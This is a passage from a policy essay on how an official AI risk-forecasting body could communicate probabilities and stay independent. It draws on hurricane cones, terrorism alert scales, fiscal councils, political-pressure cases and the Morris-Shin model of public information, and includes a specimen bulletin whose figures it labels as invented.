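LeClerc then varied how cautious the advice was. A missed freeze now cost $5,000, so the best threshold was 20%. LeClerc advised different groups to salt when the chance of a freeze reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and half of those students also saw the probability. The table gives the average expected cost of 354 students' decisions. Students with only a temperature forecast averaged $1,084.

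| Advice to salt at | Share of advice that was a false alarm | Daily cost, advice only | Daily cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

On its own, the most cautious advice was no better than no advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms but didn't significantly improve students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. When advice at the 20% threshold also included the probability, students made better decisions and followed the advice more.

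The participants were mostly 19-year-olds with a few dollars at stake, and they learned the outcome after every decision, whereas a minister might see one AI warning a year. Real evacuations are somewhat more encouraging, since LeClerc cites evidence that most people who leave unnecessarily before a hurricane would leave again. But 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed when Hurricane Ike approached in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death".

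An AI body would also produce far more false alarms than this experiment tested. If it issues warnings at a probability of 10% and is perfectly calibrated, nine in ten will be false alarms, and there is a 73% chance that the first three all will be. If the bank takes precautions at its 2% threshold, 49 out of 50 will turn out to have been unnecessary, though all of them will have been sensible. The body should explain this to users when it launches its alerts, because they will take it as an excuse if they first hear it after three false alarms.

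### The hurricane cone

US hurricane forecasters publish a map with a white cone that widens ahead of the storm. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the cone shows the probable path of the storm's centre. Forecasters make it by drawing a circle around each forecast position and joining the circles up. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years, so the centre should fall outside it about a third of the time. In 2026 the Atlantic circles had a radius of 39 nautical miles one day ahead and 200 five days ahead. The storm's winds and floods can reach far beyond the cone.

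Many people misread the cone. In 2004, the forecast line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore about 100 miles further south. That was well inside the cone, yet it surprised many residents there. For *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) interviewed officials and journalists and analysed newspapers and 962 public comments. They found that the line down the middle of the cone apparently made the track look more certain than it was. People away from the line, or just outside the cone, wrongly concluded that they were safe. The evidence doesn't show how much this affected evacuation. In a later survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, cited by Skeptical Science, nearly half thought the cone contained every possible track.

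Forecasters have improved the map slowly. They offered a version without the line in 2007 and made it the default in 2009, according to NOAA's *Cone of Uncertainty*. A newer version, which adds inland warnings, became official in May 2026 after two hurricane seasons of public feedback.

An AI forecast drawn as a line with a shaded range would invite the same mistakes. The body should state beside every 80% range that one result in five will fall outside it, and should leave out the central line when that path isn't much likelier than those near it. It could also base its ranges on its own past errors, as hurricane forecasters do when they set the size of the circles. But hurricanes follow the same physics every year, while the body's errors during a period of steady AI progress may be smaller than its errors during a period of rapid progress.

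### Terrorism colours and health emergencies

From 2002 to 2011 the United States graded the threat of terrorism by colour, from green for "low" to red for "severe". The national level never fell below yellow, the middle grade. Officials had little reason to lower it, because they would be blamed if an attack followed. They used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. A traveller who saw a yellow or orange sign learned almost nothing about where or when an attack might happen, or what to do about it.

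The system that replaced it in 2011 was meant to issue alerts only for specific threats. Each alert would have an expiry date and, where possible, details of the threat. The bar was so high that officials issued no alerts in more than four years, and in December 2015 they added a less urgent "bulletin" for general trends. The old scale had signalled a threat nearly all the time, but neither system gave a probability. Britain's threat level, which also rests on secret intelligence, has no numbers either.

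The World Health Organization had an even simpler scale. Under rules that took effect in 2007, its director-general could either declare an international health emergency or not. On 22 and 23 January 2020 the expert committee advising on the new coronavirus was split and did not recommend a declaration, but it suggested that the organisation consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general declared an emergency a week later, but many governments responded strongly only in March, when he called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the rules.

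In 2024 member states added a "pandemic emergency" tier above the existing one, and it took effect in September 2025. The new tier would have helped to signal in March 2020 that the danger had grown, but the divided committee that January needed a tier below the existing one.

An AI forecasting body should use several alert levels, each defined by a probability. For example, the chance of a precisely described event within 12 months could be below 2% for "routine", from 2% to 10% for "watch", from 10% to 30% for "warning", and above 30% for "emergency". Cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems should each have their own level, since a hospital network and a DNA supplier face different dangers. Each alert should lapse to a lower level after 90 days unless the body renews it and gives reasons. Governments may want to attach automatic rules to these levels, but that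 is a separate decision.

### A specimen bulletin

The bulletin below applies these lessons to one capability. Its evidence grades run from A, for repeated direct measurement, to D, for expert judgement with no track record on similar events.

| Specimen | All names, tests and figures are invented |
|---|---|
| Capability | AI agents breaking into computer networks without human help |
| Date of issue | 1 April 2027 |
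| Present estimate | The best released agent breaks into 14 of the 40 practice networks in the Harbour test. The best unreleased agent probably manages 16 to 22. |
| Forecast | The best released agent will break into 22 networks by 30 September 2027. A simple trend line gives 20. |
| 80% range | 17 to 30 networks. One result in five should fall outside a range like this. The last range was 15 to 24. |
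| Evidence grade | B: two independent testing teams, and access to unreleased models at three of the five largest developers |
| Hazard | There is a small probability, 6%, that by 31 March 2028 a national cyber agency will publicly state that an AI agent acting without human direction stopped a hospital, water or power service for more than 24 hours. The last issue gave 4%. |
| Evidence grade for the hazard | D |
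| Dissent | Two of the nine forecasters give 15%, because they expect criminals to steal a leading model. The other seven give between 2% and 6%. |
| Alert level | Watch (2% to 10%) |
| Resolution | An outside auditor will judge the test forecast on 15 October 2027 and the hazard forecast on 30 June 2028. |

The bank would act on the 6% and the hospital wouldn't. A power company with a 10% threshold would act only if it believed the two dissenters, so it should find out how well developers protect their models from theft. The separate evidence grades should discourage readers from treating the accuracy of the test forecasts as a reason to trust the 6%.

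A page like this may still confuse people in ways its writers don't expect. Broad and colleagues recommend formally testing forecast graphics before using them, and the body could test its page on a few hundred hospital managers, officials and journalists. Half would see only the word "watch", and half would also see the 6%. The body would ask each person how likely the event was and what they would do about it. If most of the first group took "watch" to mean a 30% chance, the body could choose a better word before anyone relied on it.

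## What would make the body independent and trusted

Readers will ignore even a clear bulletin if they think a minister or a company dictated its contents. To be taken seriously, the body would need legal authority, meaning a task and powers set out in law, such as the power to demand documents. It would also need expert authority, which comes from forecasting better than others can, and public trust, meaning people's willingness to rely on its forecasts.

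A forecasting body can have legal authority, expertise or public trust without having the other two. In 2010 Hungary's Fiscal Council criticised the government's budget plans, and parliament ended the funding for the council's economists. A new constitution then let a council of three officials veto budgets, although it had hardly any analysts. METR has expertise but no legal right to examine any company's models. The *Old Farmer's Almanac*, an American annual, has loyal readers, although two Illinois scientists who checked its weather forecasts in 1981 found them right only about half the time. Popularity is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is accurate, and a new body would need to give people better reasons to trust it.

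### Eight safeguards

Fiscal offices have long experience of making official forecasts independently of politicians. The examples below come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for the US Congress, and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for the government's budgets.

| Safeguard | Working example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
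| Founding law | Congress created the CBO by statute in 1974, so only another statute can abolish it | A minister closes the office after an unwelcome forecast |
| Appointment and dismissal | Britain's finance minister needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair | A leader replaces the forecaster with a loyalist |
| Protected budget | The Treasury sets the OBR's budget several years ahead | The government punishes criticism by cutting staff |
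| Right to information | The OBR can demand any government information it reasonably needs | Officials supply only convenient figures |
| Right to publish | The CBO publishes its estimates without clearance from the White House | A press office delays or rewrites a forecast |
| Separation from regulation and promotion | The CBO makes no policy recommendations | Forecasters defend a policy they helped to choose |
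| Conflict-of-interest rules | The CBO limits its staff's political activity and investments, and asks outside advisers to disclose theirs | Someone profits from a forecast they helped to make |
| Outside audit | British law requires an outside review of the OBR at least every five years | Repeated errors go unnoticed |

A right to publish isn't worth much if the government decides when the forecasters can start work. In September 2022 the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Investors sold the pound and government bonds, and the Bank of England intervened. Under a law passed in 2024, the OBR can assess any large tax or spending package even if the Treasury doesn't ask it to. An AI body would need the same right, or a government could avoid an awkward forecast about a new model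 by not requesting one.

An AI body should separate forecasting from policy the way the CBO does. The CBO estimates the effects of bills that lawmakers bring to it but doesn't recommend any of them. Its first director, Alice Rivlin, told her staff in 1976 not to describe a policy as wise or unwise, even by implication. The OBR, by contrast, may not examine the effects of any policies but the government's own. An AI body under that rule couldn't tell a legislature how likely an attack would be with and without a proposed law.

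Carelessness can damage even an independent office. In November 2025 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility accidentally put its budget forecast online before the finance minister gave her speech, and its chair resigned within a week. A body that held AI companies' secrets would need outside audits of its computer security as well as its forecasts.

### What happened to budget forecasts

*Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Casey, 2026) gives the usual reasons for having such offices: politicians favour deficits and think in the short term, and few people understand budgets well enough to object. The record of official forecasts supports this. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compared governments' budget forecasts with the results in 24 countries. On average, budget balances turned out worse than forecast by 0.28% of GDP one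 year ahead, 0.93% two years ahead and 1.90% three years ahead.

*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, which covers 31 countries, found that official forecasts of budgets two years ahead were more over-optimistic than private ones. Uncertainty alone can't explain the difference, because private forecasters faced it too.

A rule that depends on a forecast can make that forecast more biased. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. In Frankel and Schreger's data, breaches of this limit were common before the 2008 financial crisis, but a euro country forecast one two years ahead only once. Governments found it easier to adjust their forecasts than their budgets. Tying automatic pauses to AI forecasts, as Abaluck proposes, would create the same temptation to adjust the forecast.

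Independent forecasters seem to reduce this bias. Frankel and Schreger looked at euro countries whose deficits already exceeded 3% of GDP. Where an independent institution made its own budget forecasts, the government's forecasts were less over-optimistic by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead. These estimates come from about 200 forecasts by 15 European governments. The governments didn't have to use the independent forecasts, so the publication of a second forecast may have been enough to make them more careful. But a government that values honest forecasts may also be more likely to create such an institution. The estimates show no benefit outside the euro area, perhaps because governments there had less reason to make their forecasts too optimistic.

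Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found weaker effects in 27 EU countries. With a fiscal council, the average size of errors in forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) was smaller by about 1.1% of GDP, or two thirds of the usual error. This result barely met the loosest common standard of statistical significance. In their main model, councils had no clear effect on over-optimism about either budgets or economic growth.

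Beetsma and colleagues also checked whether councils with legal independence or protected budgets did better, and couldn't identify any feature that mattered more than the others. VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy* describes a model that led to an index meant to separate genuine councils from smokescreens, but the index scores councils on their design, so it can't show whether the design works. The case for each of the eight safeguards therefore rests mostly on episodes in which that safeguard was missing.

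More recent evidence is stronger. In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) took advantage of countries introducing independent fiscal institutions at different times. Across 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, governments' forecasts became more accurate after a country introduced one. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four or five. The delay is consistent with officials changing their habits only after outsiders have exposed their errors several times.

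### Bias inside a respected institution

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in difficulty and forecasts their economies. Its staff start from a statistical model and can adjust the results by judgement. *The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) examined the IMF's forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005 and found signs of three kinds of bias.

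As elections approached, the IMF forecast lower inflation for countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. The United States held about 17% of the votes at the IMF, enough to block the biggest decisions, which needed 85%. The IMF also forecast lower inflation for countries that owed it a lot of money. Dreher and colleagues call this "defensive forecasting", because a gloomy forecast would cast doubt on the IMF's earlier decision to lend. Countries with fixed exchange rates, where a forecast of high inflation could help to set off a crisis, also received lower inflation forecasts.

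Each bias has a likely counterpart in AI forecasting. The country that hosts or pays for the body may expect more favourable forecasts. If the body had also certified a model as safe, it would be reluctant to forecast an attack using that model, so a separate organisation should handle certification. Its staff might also soften a warning for fear of starting a panic or a race between governments. Publishing the statistical model's result beside the final forecast would let outsiders see how much the forecasters' judgement had changed it, and whether the changes were always in the same direction.

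Forecasters can be biased without pressure from above. *Even professional economists can't escape political bias* (InvestMacro, 2025) describes a study that matched American economic forecasters with their political donations and voter registrations. Republican forecasters predicted higher growth when a Republican was president. The increase was 10% to 15% of the average growth rate, or 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points if growth averages 3%, and it made their forecasts less accurate. Scoring each forecaster by name might correct this kind of bias, but protecting them from dismissal would not.

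### How far the fiscal evidence applies to AI

Beetsma and colleagues suggest that councils affected growth forecasts less than budget forecasts because many private forecasters already publish growth forecasts, so a government that strays far from them looks foolish. Hardly anyone outside the government has the information to forecast its budget. By the same reasoning, an AI body would add little to forecasts of public test scores, which several groups already make. It would add most where only developers have the evidence, as with unreleased models.

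The way fiscal offices discipline governments may not work as well for AI. A finance ministry's errors become public every year when the accounts come out. Forecasts of AI revenue and test scores can be checked as quickly, but a government that played down the chance of a catastrophe could go decades without being proved wrong. Five years of repeated scrutiny is also a long time, even for questions with quick answers. If AI models' time horizons doubled every seven months, they would grow about 380-fold while officials learned better habits.

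AI forecasts can also be biased in either direction, whereas finance ministries mostly err towards good news. A developer raising money may exaggerate what its next model can do while playing down the model's dangers. A government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals may play down the dangers too, and campaigners for regulation may exaggerate them. An AI forecasting body therefore needs protection both from people who want alarming forecasts and from people who want reassuring ones.

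### Three cases of political pressure

On 1 September 2019 President Trump wrote on Twitter that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit several states, including Alabama. Worried residents contacted the National Weather Service's Birmingham office, which soon announced that the storm would not affect Alabama. Five days later the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued an unsigned statement criticising the office for speaking in absolute terms.

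NOAA belongs to the Commerce Department. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the statement followed a request from the White House and that Commerce officials had led the work on it. A separate panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken the agency's scientific integrity policy. The policy hadn't prevented the statement, and the Senate still confirmed Jacobs as head of NOAA in October 2025. The criticism of the Birmingham office was partly right, since earlier forecasts had given part of Alabama a small chance of strong winds. If the office had published that small probability, its critics would have had less to attack.

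The second case happened under President Biden. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which forecasts hunger. On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET warned that famine was unfolding in northern Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the alert irresponsible. He objected that it assumed 65,000 to 75,000 people were still in the area, when the true number was between 7,000 and 15,000. USAID asked FEWS NET to withdraw the alert, and it did.

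A smaller population would mean fewer deaths and more food for each person, but the death rate could still reach the threshold for famine. One test is whether hunger and disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day, which is 14 deaths a day among 70,000 people and two among 10,000. An independent body could have left the alert up, printed the ambassador's objection beside it and issued a corrected version. FEWS NET couldn't easily refuse the agency that paid for it. A month later the new Trump administration froze foreign aid, and the network's website went offline for several months.

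On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump called the numbers rigged and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He offered no evidence, and her predecessor, a Trump appointee, said the accusation was groundless. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term, but the law lets the president remove a commissioner sooner. The bureau continued to revise its figures down under an acting commissioner, estimating in September that it had overcounted jobs in the year to March 2025 by 911,000.

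A law that forbids the president to dismiss the head of an AI body might not survive in court. In 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down such limits for two federal agencies. Putting the body under Congress would be safer. The CBO works this way, and the leaders of the two chambers appoint its director. The body couldn't then enforce regulations, because the court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out laws. Having no enforcement role would be an advantage for a forecaster, though another agency might have to collect the companies' reports and pass them on.

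### The American centre and the UN panel

America's AI testing centre, called CAISI until its recent renaming, has few of the eight safeguards. The Commerce Department, which also houses NOAA, created it in 2023 without a statute of its own. In 2025 the department renamed it and gave it the job of resisting foreign rules that would burden American technology. The centre has no right to see developers' models, and its halted reports suggest that it has no secure right to publish.

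IFP's plan would also give the centre two jobs that conflict with forecasting. The centre would work on verification in a consortium with industry, and help American companies stop rivals copying their models. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust a forecast from an office whose duties include protecting American companies from Chinese competitors. Both jobs may be worth doing, so Congress could leave them with the centre and give the forecasts to a separate office with a right to see the centre's results.

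The UN panel has broader political backing. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The members include two Americans and two Chinese, but the United States, which has most of the leading developers, doesn't accept the panel's authority. The vote also didn't give the panel any right to see unreleased models.

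*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, suggests another way to balance science and politics. Independent experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 states would approve it. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. One government therefore couldn't block a sentence, as it could under a unanimity rule.

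The plan would work less well for forecasts. With 40 states, 27 could vote to change a probability from 10% to 2%, and if 14 refused to approve the report, none of its forecasts would appear. States should be able to publish their own probability in a footnote but not change the experts' number. The states could later find out whose forecast was better.

### Who pays the experts

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and use the FrontierMath benchmark to show what can go wrong. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems.

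OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders couldn't check whether it did. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had announced and probably used less computing power. Epoch AI was willing to publish a result that embarrassed its funder, but the secrecy had given people a reason to doubt its other results. A forecasting body should disclose who paid for a test before anyone sees the scores, and give more weight to tests it has run itself. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that outside evaluations often produce much lower scores than developers report.

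Evaluators who receive no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Suppose three evaluators examine the same model and honestly estimate the chance that someone will use it in a serious cyberattack at 5%, 10% and 15%. If the developer invites back only the one who said 5%, the public will soon see only low estimates. A forecasting body could prevent this by choosing the evaluators itself, preferably at random, and paying them from a fee charged to every large developer.

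Such a fee could be tiny, since 0.01% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue would cover the American testing centre's yearly allocation. The law should fix the total in advance and divide it among the companies, because a fee that rose with their revenue would give the body a stake in their growth.

Staff can have conflicts of interest too. A forecaster with $1 million of shares in an AI company would gain $50,000 if a favorable bulletin raised the share price by 5%. One who hopes to work for a developer next year may avoid offending it. The body could ban staff from owning such shares and make them wait, say, a year before joining a company they had assessed.

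Money from people who worry about AI can raise doubts similar to those about money from OpenAI. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, prioritises the risks of advanced AI and has supported both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute has published superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk alongside specialists' higher ones, so the funding doesn't seem to have dictated the results, though sceptics will still ask about it. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and laboratory staff often belong to the same social circles, which can lead them to make the same mistakes even without financial ties.

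Strict rules against industry ties would exclude the people who know most about unreleased models, because they work for the companies developing them. Morse and colleagues would bar anyone with current industry or government ties from the UN panel's main committee, but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. They would also give industry a separate advisory council. A forecasting body could similarly take evidence from company researchers but have people with nothing to gain from the forecasts set the probabilities.

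### Trust across parties and between rival states

A forecaster earns trust from opponents by publishing findings its sponsors dislike. In 1994 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), under a director chosen by Democratic leaders, estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add about $70 billion to deficits over six years, although the White House had promised savings. In 2017, under a director chosen by Republicans, it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Both parties still use the CBO's estimates, though both have attacked it.

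Findings that damage a sponsor's interests are strong evidence that a forecasting body is independent. Suppose China thinks there is only a 20% chance that an American body is independent. Suppose also that an independent body would call a leading American model dangerous in 30% of its reports, and a government-controlled one would do so in 3%. After one such report, China should raise its estimate that the body is independent to 71%, while one reassuring report should lower it only to 15%. The finding has to damage the sponsor's interests because a controlled body could appear independent by criticising a model that nobody cares about.

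Congress could require leaders of both parties to agree on the director, so that neither could choose a loyalist. A dispute could leave the post empty unless the law named a temporary replacement. The two parties' experts could also agree on questions and resolution criteria before anyone makes a forecast, because agreeing on what counts as a serious AI-driven cyberattack is easier before one party has been blamed for an attack.

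Rival states have shared a research institution before. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna to study problems such as energy and pollution. Its first director was American and the chair of its council was Soviet. Its members were scientific academies and similar organisations rather than governments. When the Reagan administration withdrew support in the early 1980s, another academy took over the American membership, and the institute still exists.

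The institute worked mostly on problems that didn't require either side to reveal military secrets. A joint American and Chinese body could start similarly, by forecasting public test scores, chip production and AI incidents already reported in the press. Each side could run the calculations and check the results itself. This could show whether experts from the two countries were able to publish unwelcome forecasts together without losing their jobs. It would not give either government a reason to trust the body about the other's unreleased models.

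## One official forecast or several competing ones

If the United States and China can't agree on a joint body, each may set up its own, and private groups will keep publishing forecasts. Officials could then have five or six forecasts of the same danger. Having several might help them plan but could confuse them in an emergency.

### The case for one voice

The publisher Tudor Rose describes national weather services as "the single authoritative voice on weather warnings" in their countries. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, keeps a register of the authorities that issue warnings for each area. According to WMO's *Meteorological cooperation to enhance global multi-hazard alert systems (GMAS)*, the register makes it possible to recognise which warnings are official.

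The rule exists because people in an emergency have little time to compare sources. If one agency told hospitals to disconnect their networks and another told them not to, many would lose an hour finding out whom to believe. WMO's *Communicating for Life-saving Action* warns that patchwork alerting can be dangerous when people miss alerts or get confusing messages that are hard to confirm. WMO's *Global Multi-hazard Alert System (GMAS)* also credits authoritative warnings with reducing deaths and damage. That supports having official warnings, but it doesn't show that competing warnings would have done worse. The WMO also represents the services that benefit from the rule.

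The weather rule covers only warnings, not forecasts. Private companies sell their own forecasts, and official forecasters compare several computer models before they issue a warning. About a week before Hurricane Sandy reached the American coast in October 2012, the leading European model showed it turning towards land while the main American model still showed it heading out to sea, and American forecasters could look at both.

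The rule also gives each area its own official source of warnings, so there are many such sources worldwide. A tornado warning in Kansas can't contradict one in Japan. But people all over the world can use an AI model within hours of its release in California, so American and Chinese warnings about it would reach many of the same people.

A single forecast could also help negotiators. The 195 member governments of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, approve the summaries of its reports line by line. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) say that delegates at UN climate talks don't usually question the approved text, so they can argue about what to do without first arguing about the science. In one of the four scenarios, interest groups use AI to write rival versions of the reports, and readers "shop for" the one they like.

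When there are several competing forecasts, people can quote whichever one suits their case. Suppose five competent forecasters put the chance of a serious AI-driven attack at 4%, 7%, 10%, 14% and 20%. A developer resisting a new rule can quote the 4% and a campaigner can quote the 20%, and neither is lying. If a treaty required inspections once the chance passed 10%, its drafters would have to specify whose forecast counted.

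Finally, a single body is safer and cheaper when the evidence is secret. If each body with access to the developers' secrets had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, the yearly chance of at least one serious leak would be 2% with one body and about 10% with five. Five bodies dealing with five developers would also need 25 access agreements instead of five, and they would compete to hire the few people who have both a security clearance and a good forecasting record.

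### When everyone relies on the same forecast

In April 2020 the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projected about 60,000 American deaths from COVID-19 by early August. White House officials relied heavily on the institute's model. The death toll passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by early August. Epidemiologists had criticised the model's method, which assumed that deaths would fall about as quickly as they had risen. Officials who had compared several models would at least have known that the experts disagreed.

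A single body is also an easier target for anyone who wants to influence its forecasts. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of getting any given body to soften a forecast. If there are three bodies and officials use the middle forecast, the company has to succeed with at least two of them, and the chance of that is about 10%. The added protection depends on the bodies being independent of one another, so three offices that rely on the same minister for money offer little more protection than one.

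### Consensus and bad news

A body whose members must agree may leave out whatever they can't agree on. The best-known example is the IPCC's 2007 report. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to the expected outcomes and away from more extreme ones. Their main example, reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, was sea level.

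The report's summary gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres for the rise in sea level by 2100. It left out rapid changes in the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, which were already affecting sea level but which the models of the time couldn't represent. The previous report, in 2001, had put the top of the range at 88 centimetres. Scientists had become less sure about the ice since then, but someone comparing the two summaries would have thought that the worst case had improved. Oppenheimer and colleagues pointed out that the IPCC could have asked experts for estimates instead of relying only on models.

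In *A closer look at the IPCC report*, Solomon, Alley and colleagues replied in 2008 that this account was misleading. According to Skeptical Science, they argued that the report had openly said that no consensus was possible on how much fast melting might add. Susan Solomon was defending her own work, since she had co-chaired the group that wrote the report, but the summary did say that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range and that larger values were possible. Both sides can be right, because a planner who designs a sea wall using only the figure of 59 centimetres misses the caveat. The next report, in 2013, included some of the rapid ice changes and put the top of the range at 98 centimetres, though it also used different emissions scenarios.

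*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, concluded that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The paper collected earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had simulated, and none of the IPCC's projections had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. But the first report, in 1990, had projected more warming than followed, and later temperature projections were about right.

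They acknowledged that they had looked at only a small share of all climate projections. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote both papers, so the second isn't fully independent support for the first. And if the cause is scientists' habitual restraint, creating more bodies won't necessarily fix it, because equally cautious panels could all leave out the same bad news.

Government approval can soften a report further. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025) describes governments rewording and removing parts of the summaries during line-by-line sessions. Because approval requires consensus, the text has to accommodate every strongly held objection, although governments can ask to have a differing view recorded. Hughes also sees a benefit in the process, because governments that have worked through a report feel some ownership of it. A forecasting body would gain less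 from such bargaining than the IPCC does from negotiating wording, because a probability that governments have negotiated is no longer a forecast.

The UN's AI panel doesn't need governments to approve its text, but it requires broad scientific consensus for each finding. Its co-chair Maria Ressa still summed up its 2026 report by saying that "control is not guaranteed", according to The National. A consensus rule therefore doesn't exclude all bad news, even if it makes probabilities hard to publish.

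The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thinks the IPCC is biased in the other direction. In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, it opposes a similar panel for AI because critics have found the IPCC too pessimistic and prone to groupthink, and have accused governments of stacking its teams with scientists who share their views. It also fears that an AI panel might end up approving models before their release. The comparisons that Brysse and colleagues collected mostly contradict the charge of pessimism. The worry about groupthink is harder to dismiss, and Oppenheimer and colleagues share a version of it. A panel under pressure to conform could exaggerate AI's dangers as easily as it could play them down, depending on which view its members thought respectable.

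Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should organise scientific consensus on AI policy, and that parallel efforts could fragment it. A single process makes sense for questions such as whether a safety technique works, where governments want to know what the field accepts. With forecasts, officials also need to know how experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues say that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, and that officials should be able to see whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. They also want several kinds of institution, including universities, governments and international partnerships, to be able to check influential forecasting models. This recommendation concerns checking forecasts, so it is compatible with a single official publisher.

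### Can a public forecast do harm?

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that even an honest and unbiased official forecast can leave people worse off, because they pay too much attention to it.

Suppose many banks are deciding how much to spend on defence against AI-driven attacks. The right amount depends on how capable the attackers will be, which nobody knows. Each bank has a private estimate from its own security staff, and all the banks see the official forecast. Each bank wants to spend the right amount, but it also wants to spend about as much as the others, because managers who spend far more or less than the rest look wasteful or negligent. It puts weight *r* on matching the others and 1 − *r* on getting the amount right. Morris and Shin assume that society gains nothing from the matching, because whatever one bank gains by better guessing what the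 others will do, the others lose.

The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its average squared error. Let β be the precision of each private estimate and α the precision of the public forecast. A bank that cared only about accuracy would give the public forecast a weight of α/(α + β). But each bank knows that the others have seen the same forecast, and it can't see their private estimates, so the forecast also helps it predict what they will do. In equilibrium each bank therefore gives the forecast the larger weight α/[α + β(1 − *r*)].

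If a bank gives the public forecast a weight of *w*, its expected squared error is *w*²/α + (1 − *w*)²/β. Putting in the equilibrium weight gives the expected loss:

[α + β(1 − *r*)²] / [α + β(1 − *r*)]²

The table shows the results for *r* = 0.75 and β = 1.

| Precision of the public forecast (α) | Weight banks give it | Most accurate weight | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no forecast) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
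| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

With a precision of 1/8, the public forecast has an average squared error of 8. The banks' loss would be lowest, at 0.89, if they gave the forecast a weight of one ninth. They actually give it a weight of one third, so its errors contribute 0.89 to their loss and the errors in their private estimates contribute another 0.44, for a total of 1.33. Each bank is behaving sensibly, and none would do better by being the only one to ignore the forecast, but they would all be better off if nobody had published it.

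Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but disputed what people had concluded from it. Making a public forecast more precise does harm only if α is less than β(2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). This limit is highest when *r* is 0.75, where it equals an eighth of β, and if *r* is a half or less, more precision never does harm. For more precision to do harm, the public forecast's average squared error would therefore have to be more than eight times that of a typical private estimate. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any single firm does.

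Svensson also found that having a public forecast is worse than having none only if α is below β(2*r* − 1), which is half of β in the table. A forecast as precise as the private estimates always helps.

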